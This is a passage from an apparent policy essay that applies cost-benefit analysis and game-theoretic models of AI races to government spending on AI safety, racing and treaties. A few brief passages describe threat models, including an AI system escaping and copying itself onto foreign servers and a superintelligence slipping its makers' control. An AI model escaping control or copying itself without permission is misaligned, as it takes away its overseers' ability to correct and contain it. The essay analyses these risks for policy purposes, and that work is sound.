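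Governments can reject this reasoning, and the US government recently did so in a case with far better evidence than there is for AI risk. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* reported that the EPA would stop putting a dollar value on the lives saved by cutting two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who more than forty years ago helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Newsday that using a value of zero was "unprecedented". An administration that finds these estimates too uncertain, after decades of research on deaths from air pollution, is unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars based on guesses about superintelligence.

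### When the risk is no longer small

The largest numbers in the table shouldn't be read as budgets, because economists designed the value of a statistical life for small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000 in a year. A cut of 0.1 percentage points over a decade is about that size, and it works out at $1,420 per American per year, a large sum but one people could conceivably pay. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1.42 million to each American, which is more than most Americans have. The lives of the whole population would come to $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 times the country's annual GDP.

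At that scale, the multiplication no longer describes what people would pay, though a 10% risk is no less serious for that. People in that much danger might give up most of what they own to escape it. A government would have to ask how much hardship its citizens would accept, and it can't work that out from a price based on the wages of miners and roofers.

The price put on a year of healthy life matters for small risks too. American medical researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 when judging treatments, while the health department uses $726,000 for regulations, at a 3% discount rate. When Shulman and Thornley tried $100,000, roughly the medical threshold brought up to date, their cautious estimate of their programme's benefit fell to $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions, although they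 believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The argument is probably weakest here. Shulman and Thornley offer no direct evidence that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar and think it plausible that the programme would clear it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes the assumption explicit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an average American who splits each year's income between ordinary consumption and AI safety for ten years, after which AI may or may not kill everyone. If the country spends a share x of its income on safety each year, the risk is

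δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that fraction. Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations.

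On these assumptions the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer is sensitive to the inputs:

- With a starting risk of 0.5%, it falls to 8.3% of GDP, and with 2% it rises to 23.2%.
- If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%.
- If one future generation the size of the present one counts as well, it rises to 29.5%.

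Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

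These results look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $134,000 per American at Jones's income figure of $85,000. In return, each American's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost. The results seem to be too high because the March 2025 draft counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. If the lost consumption is subtracted in all ten years, a 1% risk justifies no spending in the baseline, and it takes a risk of about 10% to justify spending 15.8%.

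That removes much of the model's support for spending 1% of GDP on a 1% risk, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety is worth paying for, because Jones is also very pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP of $31 trillion lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley think that $400 billion would remove at least a tenth of a point from the three risks together, which makes their programme about 30 times as effective per dollar. They also expect returns to fall steeply once governments have paid for the best measures. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars buys hardly more safety than the hundredth billion, so the formula may leave out the cheap options that a government would start with.

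Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid the problem by calculating what society would pay, every year forever, to enjoy the benefits of advanced AI with no danger at all. Even with the very low risk that they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society would pay at least 10% of consumption. This is an upper limit on what complete safety would be worth and doesn't show whether complete safety is achievable.

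A government can also ask how small a benefit would justify a programme's cost. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI would pay for itself if it cut each American's risk of death by about 1 in 480,000, or 1 in 245,000 if the benefit came ten years later and the government discounted it at 7% a year. Well-chosen research seems likely to do better than that, but this isn't certain, since some safety work also makes AI systems more useful and could speed up the race to build them. Spending $310 billion a year would need to reduce the risk much more to be worthwhile, and there may not be enough good researchers and projects to absorb the money.

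### What the calculation leaves out about the future

Ord, whose risk estimates the paper uses, disagreed with its authors about longtermism in an online exchange. Ord denied that caring about future people commits a government to ruinous sacrifices. Most people think that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, yet they don't conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from some people to benefit others. The same limits can apply between generations. Ord proposed that the world spend at least 100 times as much on existential risks as it was spending, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term goal, and thought this was close to what the paper recommended.

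One of the authors replied that 1% seemed a good target, but that $400 billion was the cost of their programme for a decade, not a year. The author agreed that some arguments about the future don't lead to extreme conclusions, but said that an official can't use them to work out how much safety a billion dollars has to buy. Ord seems right that longtermists needn't be fanatics, but the reply is also good, because a finance ministry needs to know when to stop spending.

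Ord also mentioned Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. Someone who sees humanity as an unbroken chain of 10,000 generations may feel strongly that their own generation should not break it. Burke is a hero to conservatives, and this idea should appeal to nationalists at least as much as to cosmopolitans. It gives a government with a w of 0 a reason to spend more on AI safety than the safety of its living citizens alone would justify.

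Shulman and Thornley would have the government budget for citizens' concern for humanity's future by asking what they would pay to act on it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. By the same method, if Americans would pay to keep people in other countries safe, a government that cares only about what Americans want has to count that too.

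## How much risk of catastrophe would each view accept to win a race?

If a rival is also building advanced AI, a government that takes precautions may let the rival finish first. How much risk the government will run to prevent that depends largely on its enmity, e, which is how much worse it considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe. Nationalists probably tend to have a higher e than cosmopolitans, though beliefs about the rival can reverse this. Nobody has measured any government's enmity, so the values of e and the risks in the examples are illustrative.

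### How enmity makes a leader careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

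Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose that the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its AI would then be safe with probability s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

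s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The leader can therefore take precautions up to D/e without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to take fewer, since it wins anyway. Its safety level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1, which is also the paper's result. With a lead of 0.1, a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the model gives:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
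|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, e, but in their derivation the leader's safety level depends on the follower's enmity. A cosmopolitan leader with no enmity toward the follower would still cut its safety to 0.1 if the follower's enmity were 1, because each cut by the follower would force the leader to cut too. Such a leader might do better to let the follower win early, while both were still careful. The model leaves out this option because teams in it cannot commit to losing.

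### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team's capability vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When all capabilities are public, the best of n teams leads the second best by µ/(n + 1) on average. As long as µ is no larger than e, the leader's average safety is then µ/(e(n + 1)), and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

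| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is a race that depends mostly on skill and in which each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

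In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) likewise finds that each company races harder when it has more competitors. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the paper's only result here is the comparison between racing and the shared limit.

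The finding about information is less secure. The paper's abstract says that danger rises as teams learn more about one another and themselves, but the table shows an exception at e = 0.5, where making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. More importantly, Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm may then hold back because it expects its rival to notice and retaliate if it speeds up. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes holding back harder to sustain. Gan considers the extreme case where every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to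 the pace they would choose together.

Governments have years to watch and respond to each other, so they resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms more than Armstrong's teams. Information about a rival is therefore more likely to help than to harm, except perhaps near the end of the race.

### The risk a state would run to win

The next example leaves out how a race unfolds and looks at a single decision. Suppose a state is certain to win if it races. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r the risk if it holds back and the rival builds advanced AI first. Using the same values for the outcomes, racing is worth 1 − p and holding back is worth (1 − r)(1 − e). Racing pays if

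p < 1 − (1 − r)(1 − e)

With r at 10%, a state with an e of 0.8 would race at any risk below 82%, while a state with an e of 0.1 would race only if the risk were below 19%.

Part of that risk would exist anyway, because the rival's AI might also go wrong. The race risk, the added chance of catastrophe that the state accepts to win, is p − r. At the threshold it equals e(1 − r), which is 72 percentage points for the first state, 9 for the second, and zero for a state with no enmity.

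Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. On these numbers, a government would accept a total risk of up to 19% even if it regarded a rival's victory as only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe.

### What a joint delay changes

The threshold applies when the only alternative to winning is losing. Suppose instead that both states can agree to a joint delay, that each can verify the other's compliance, and that each values the delay at 0.95. The missing 0.05 covers the benefits they give up by waiting and whatever danger remains. Racing now is better than delay only if 1 − p is above 0.95, so both states refuse to race at any risk above 5%. Enmity no longer affects the result, because the rival doesn't win if the state holds back.

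It is also unrealistic to assume that a state is certain to win. If each side has an even chance, a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 1 − e/2, which is 0.6 for the state with an e of 0.8 and 0.95 for the state with an e of 0.1. The delay is worth 0.95 to each, so the more hostile state gains 0.35 by accepting it and the other is indifferent. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the more hostile state gains 0.41 by accepting the delay and the other gains about 0.1. The more hostile state would have to be at least 94% sure of winning to prefer even a race with no risk of catastrophe to the delay.

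*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also supports this. Its model treats conquest by a rival as just as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover, which amounts to an e of 1. The paper acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make breaking an agreement more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low. This is because a state that finds losing more tolerable has less to fear from a race.

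The hostile state also has more to lose if the other side cheats. Suppose that the race would be even, that a cheating rival would certainly win, and that either case would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Being cheated then leaves the hostile state with 0.18 and the milder one with 0.81. The hostile state should accept the delay if it thinks the rival is at least 47% likely to comply, while the milder one needs a likelihood of only 32%. Because the hostile state needs more confidence in its rival, it will probably insist on stricter checks. Such checks may work only for a time. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), growth in computing power during a pause steadily shortens the time each country has to respond to a secret advance, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

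The example's most questionable assumption is that hostile and friendly states both value the delay at 0.95. That is plausible only if the agreement also settles what happens afterwards, for instance by ensuring that neither side dominates the other. If the delay merely postpones an even race, which then ends safely, it is worth 0.95 to the friendly state but only 0.6 to the hostile one. A hostile state that was sure of winning today would then accept up to a 40% risk of catastrophe rather than wait.

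Roussel and colleagues model a pause of this kind, in which either state may still win in the end. They use two numbers, the advantage of winning (W) and the harm of uncontrolled superintelligence (C). Rescaled so that catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win as 1, these combine into a single enmity, e = W/(1 + C). Two equally capable states that face a 15% risk from racing then behave as follows, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper considers:

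- If e is above about 0.39, the only stable outcome is a race. A state that races while its equal pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and that is worth the risk.
- Between about 0.10 and 0.39, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Below about 0.10, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the patriot who put C at 1.5 has an e of 0.4 and would race. The patriot who put C at 100, thinking of distant descendants, has an e of 0.01 and would pause even if the rival raced. How much a nationalist cares about the future can therefore matter more than how much they dislike the rival.

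Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated AGI programme. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

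### Would a bigger catastrophe stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not deter a race. If the AI is equally likely to go wrong whoever deploys it, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when a side compares racing with letting its rival win. Racing is then the better choice if the rival's win would be even slightly worse than its own, unless catastrophe is certain. Tan also describes a "suicide region", in which each side deploys AI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if the other side deploys first. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Tan predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race either.

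The algebra is right, but it assumes that if the state holds back, the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues describe the choice whether to start one. If holding back gives both sides time to make AI safer, the catastrophe term no longer cancels out.

Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time is constant while AI is ahead of safety. There are two cutoffs:

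- Below (1 − g)(α − β), a lasting joint slowdown can't hold, and racing is stable.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into either racing or holding back.
- Above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

So in this model a higher risk does restrain the race. The model also fits the earlier result about hostile states and joint delays. The parameter β measures how much a rival's progress hurts, so it works somewhat like enmity. With α = 2 and g = 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.8 moves the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the upper one at 1. Firms that hurt each other more can sustain a slowdown at a much lower risk, because racing together gains them little, but they can still get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their results might apply to the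 United States and China.

Tan's assumption seems reasonable for the last weeks of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and there is no time to negotiate, but it is much less reasonable for the years before. Companies can also race at a loss when they are further from the finish than Tan supposes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

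Some models predict a race only because of how they define governments' goals. In a short passage on geopolitics, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security score equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The score has no term for catastrophe, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The score may describe how some defence ministries think, but it can't show that racing serves a nation's interest, because it leaves out the main reason not to race.

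### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong's model a tie is the most dangerous position, because neither side can take precautions without falling behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this isn't always so. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At each stage a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Extra power improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the two of them alike. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, which are Armstrong's payoffs shifted by a constant.

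Enmity has the simplest effect. More of it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, at least if the states settle on the safest stable outcome available to them. Stafford and colleagues give the example that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up, but Russia might. A British nationalist who gave foreigners no weight could still feel little enmity towards the United States.

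How a state's position in the race affects its risk-taking depends on how hostile it is to its rival. A state that is behind and only mildly hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, tends to wait. A hostile state with fairly good technology risks using what it has. If that state catches up, the danger to both states can fall, because it understands the technology better and can get the same power with less risk. This effect is missing from Armstrong's model because catching up in that model brings no new knowledge about safety.

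*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. About 340 participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more in each round but raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the main prediction, people took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. Further analysis suggested that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players copied opponents who had just chosen it.

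The copying was clearer than the effect of position, which was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat a shared catastrophe. Still, it gives some support to the idea that competitors respond more to each other than to the size of the danger.

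Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version of its technology if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only when they are level in the race. Below 17%, they use it at every stage, so the overall risk jumps even though each attempt is safer. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk. This problem is more likely between mild rivals than bitter ones, because bitter rivals would use the dangerous version anyway. The United States and China may therefore have less reason to worry about it than friendlier countries.

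### When a cosmopolitan would race

Enmity combines two things that a government could hold separately: how little it cares about foreigners, and how badly it thinks a rival would rule. Suppose an American victory would give everyone in the world a life worth 1. There are about 23.5 foreigners for every American, so the enmity of an American government depends as follows on its foreign weight (w) and on what it expects from a rival's victory:

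| Foreign weight (w) | Expected result of a rival's safe victory | Enmity (e) | Total risk accepted to win, if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Americans' lives fall to 0.9 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0 | Americans' lives fall to 0.2 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 0.1 | Americans' lives fall to 0.2, others' stay at 1 | 0.24 | 31% |
| 1 | Americans' lives fall to 0.2, others' stay at 1 | 0.03 | 13% |
| 1 | Everyone's lives fall to 0.2 | 0.8 | 82% |

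The last row describes a cosmopolitan who would accept the same enormous risk as a fierce nationalist. This cosmopolitan might believe that a rival dictatorship with superintelligence would rule the whole world, that nobody could overthrow it once machines had replaced its soldiers and police, and that most people would be miserable under it. Because they count all 8 billion people equally, they would have a strong reason to prevent this. On that view, democracies that slow down out of caution put everyone's freedom at risk, including that of the rival's own citizens.

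By a related argument, a state that doesn't mind who wins should still race if it thinks its rival is careless. If it puts r at 50% for that reason, it should race at any risk below 50%. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and finds it in how the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have justified racing. The more harm a state expects from a catastrophe, the more eager it becomes to beat a rival it considers less careful, so the people most worried about AI may race the hardest.

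Tan replies that both sides can reason this way. If each thinks its own project carries a 10% risk and its rival's a 50% risk, both will race, and the race will make both projects more dangerous. At least one of them must be wrong about who is more careful. People tend to trust their own side, so a government should discount its own confidence, though this doesn't mean all governments are equally careful or free.

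A cosmopolitan should also be uncertain about how a rival would rule. If lives are equally likely to fall to 0.2 or only to 0.9, e is 0.45 and the acceptable risk falls from 82% to about 50%. The chance that the home government would abuse its victory matters less. If an American win had a 25% chance of producing an equally bad tyranny, the acceptable risk would fall only to about 78%.

Fear of a rival can also persist after the rival is no longer a threat. Stafford and colleagues note that the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one. It still ran the first test two months after Germany surrendered, despite the worry that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

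The best reply is that this argument compares racing with a rival's victory and leaves out a joint delay. A cosmopolitan who fears a worldwide tyranny should also fear an evenly matched race, which has a 50% chance of producing one. On the earlier numbers, a state with an e of 0.8 would need to be 94% sure of winning to prefer racing to a delay worth 0.95. The case for racing is therefore strong only if the rival would refuse every acceptable delay, would probably cheat, or would be just as likely to win in the end despite the delay.

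## Which safety measures would self-interested states adopt, and which would they leave undone?

A government that spends money on safety pays the whole cost, while people in every country share the benefit. Suppose a safety project costs $300 billion and is worth $100 billion to each of ten countries. The world would gain $1 trillion for $300 billion, but a country that paid for the project alone would lose $200 billion. If all ten split the bill, each would pay $30 billion and gain $70 billion overall. Each would do even better by letting the other nine pay, since it would get its $100 billion benefit anyway.

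Economists call this free-riding, and it threatens any global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country contributed. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) warns that in such cases the efficient outcome may not last when each country decides for itself.

How much a country cares about foreigners changes the result. If a country receives a share s of the world's benefit, B, it will pay the full cost, c, alone only if

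[s + w(1 − s)]B > c

In the example, s is 0.1, so a country with a w above about 0.22 would pay for the whole project itself. A country with a w of 0 would do so only if the project cost less than $100 billion.

### Two games

Free-riding on funding is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. A race may instead be an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too.

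The same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is. As before, let a state's own safe victory be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a joint delay 0.95. Both states have an enmity of 0.5, so each values the other's safe victory at half its own. A state that races alone is sure to win, and two racers have equal chances. If racing carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the result is a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

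| Risk of 2% | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.49, 0.98 |
| **A races** | 0.98, 0.49 | 0.74, 0.74 |

Racing is better for A in both columns, so both states race and get 0.74 when they could have had 0.95. If the risk is 20%, it becomes an assurance game:

| Risk of 20% | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A races** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60 |

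A now prefers to show restraint if B does, and to race if B races. As in the earlier example of a joint delay, A's preference changes at a risk of 5%, and neither state has to care about the other's people for this to happen.

In the second game, A still has to guess what B will do. At a 20% risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 57% likely to do the same. At a 40% risk, that threshold falls to 30%. If a second racer made the race much more dangerous, A might hold back regardless of what B did. For example, if the risk with one racer is 20%, A should hold back even if B races once the risk with two racers exceeds about 47%.

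A government's choices depend on how much risk it believes there is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that governments will disagree widely about this. Some will see a contest for superintelligence that they must win. Others will dismiss superintelligence and see an ordinary technological race, which doesn't call for the kind of cooperation that nuclear weapons do. A government that dismisses superintelligence will think the risk is close to zero and act on that belief, even if its rival is acting on a higher estimate.

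States may also differ in strength. In what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the state behind sees a small chance to overtake and races. They also find that pausing is in a state's interest under a wider range of conditions when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. They think opinion is moving towards restraint, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium and with which two of the authors are affiliated, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its finding. It also surveyed the public, who may see a larger risk than the officials who would have to negotiate.

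### Six measures

The next table gives a judgment on whether a government with w = 0 would adopt each of six measures, assuming it takes the risk seriously.

| Measure | Does it pay when w = 0? | What the government would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Securing models and testing them at home | Yes, alone | Tests for harms that fall only on foreigners |
| Incident warnings | Alone if foreign help is needed to contain the incident, otherwise only if matched | Warnings that reveal a weakness |
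| Shared testing methods | Usually alone | Sharing methods that also make a rival's AI more useful |
| Verified joint delay | Only if matched | Delay when it is almost sure to win |
| A halt | Only if matched by every state able to build the AI | A very long halt, unless future citizens count |
| Paying for safety abroad | Alone if the danger could reach home, otherwise it needs w above 0 | Protection against harms that stay abroad |

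A government that wants to win the race has an especially strong reason to secure its models. A rival that steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can close much of the gap at little cost. Testing is less certain because it takes time, and a government that feels behind may cut it short.

If an American AI system escaped and copied itself onto servers in Asia, the United States would need Asian governments to find it and shut it down, so it would have a selfish reason to warn them quickly. It would have less reason to report an accident it had already contained, since the report might expose a flaw that rivals could use. It might still report the accident if it expected similar reports in return.

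A halt would require much more of governments than a delay. Barnett and Scher propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They argue that even people who doubt AI will escape control should want one, because it would also help against terrorism. Building the switch might well appeal to a self-interested state, but using it would be harder to justify, because Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades.

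If AI medicine would otherwise prevent a tenth of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year, a 20-year halt would lead to 6 million more American deaths, or about 1.8% of the population. A government that counts only living Americans should accept the halt only if it cut their risk of death from AI by more than 1.8 percentage points. Christiano's estimates would easily justify the halt, but the professional forecasters' estimates would not. If future Americans count too, a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough.

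w matters most when a state decides whether to pay for safety abroad, but even a small w can justify paying. Suppose a $10 billion programme would save 20,000 statistical lives in poor countries from AI-assisted epidemics, and none in the United States. At the American value of $14.2 million each, those lives are worth $284 billion. The United States should pay for the programme if its w is above about 0.04, but not if its w is 0.

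### When national interest was enough

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a treaty that national interest could justify. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans and refrigerators and damage the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Its chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick (2005), told the Senate that the treaty had imposed substantial short-term costs to guard against dangers that were still speculative.

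The US government nevertheless expected a large net benefit. The table shows the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, which Barrett reported and *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduced. Monetary values are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
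| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Cutting CFCs alone would have returned the United States about $65 for every dollar spent, and the treaty about $170. The United States therefore had reason to act even if no other country did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1983 it began asking other countries to do the same. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage, since other countries' emissions would have destroyed nearly as much ozone by 2100 anyway.

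The estimates depend heavily on benefits to Americans who had not yet been born. They assume more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls. A separate worldwide estimate, which stops at 2060, is that the treaty would prevent only about 330,000 such deaths. Sunstein notes that the low discount rate behind the American figures can be read as altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. National interest was enough in this case partly because the government counted benefits far into the future, so the example is less purely selfish than it looks. Still, with a benefit 65 times the cost, acting alone could have been worthwhile even at a substantially higher discount rate.

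Other countries needed more persuading. Britain resisted because a large British company made CFCs, and developing countries saw little reason to give up cheap refrigeration for a problem that richer countries had caused. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett explains how the treaty brought them in. Rich countries paid poorer ones the extra cost of complying, over $2.5 billion by the time he wrote. Members also threatened to stop trading CFCs and products containing them with any country that stayed out. Everyone believed the threat, so members never had to carry it out. Even a US government with a w of 0 could have supported the payments, because CFCs from India or China would have harmed Americans too.

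AI meets some of the same conditions. Losing control of it would harm every country, and security and testing cost little compared with the losses they could prevent. American companies lead the field, so American rules would cover much of today's danger, as they did when the United States used nearly half the world's CFCs. But acting alone would protect the United States for a much shorter time. A CFC ban by the United States alone would still have made a clear difference in 2050, whereas American AI companies lead Chinese ones by roughly a year or less.

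Three other conditions look worse:

- CFC makers could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest, came to support international controls once it saw a market for them. AI companies could sell safer and narrower systems, but nobody knows whether these would earn as much.
- Scientists found a hole in the ozone layer the size of the United States. The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming, but it didn't measure the danger from superintelligence in the way that instruments measured missing ozone.
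- A country that went on making CFCs gained some sales, but no power over its neighbours. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a great deal.

The last difference is probably the most important. Montreal is therefore a reason for optimism about the measures in the table of six that require little sacrifice, but it is much weaker evidence about a joint delay.

### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence often compare it to the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. The case assumes both that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough even to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and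 derive three dangers of racing from them.

The first danger of a race to superintelligence is war. If a finished American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. The United States could escape this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. If China doesn't understand the stakes, there is no race to win. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. And if China expects to win, the race is so close that the United States has no lead to use for safety work. Without good security, China can steal the technology and keep up, but good security gives China more reason to attack.

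The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, since rivals could keep up with anything slower, and that fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control each new system.

Even a successful project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend by making a power grab at home much easier. A race increases this risk because it calls for speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight.

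Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, each should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore say that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" and still work.

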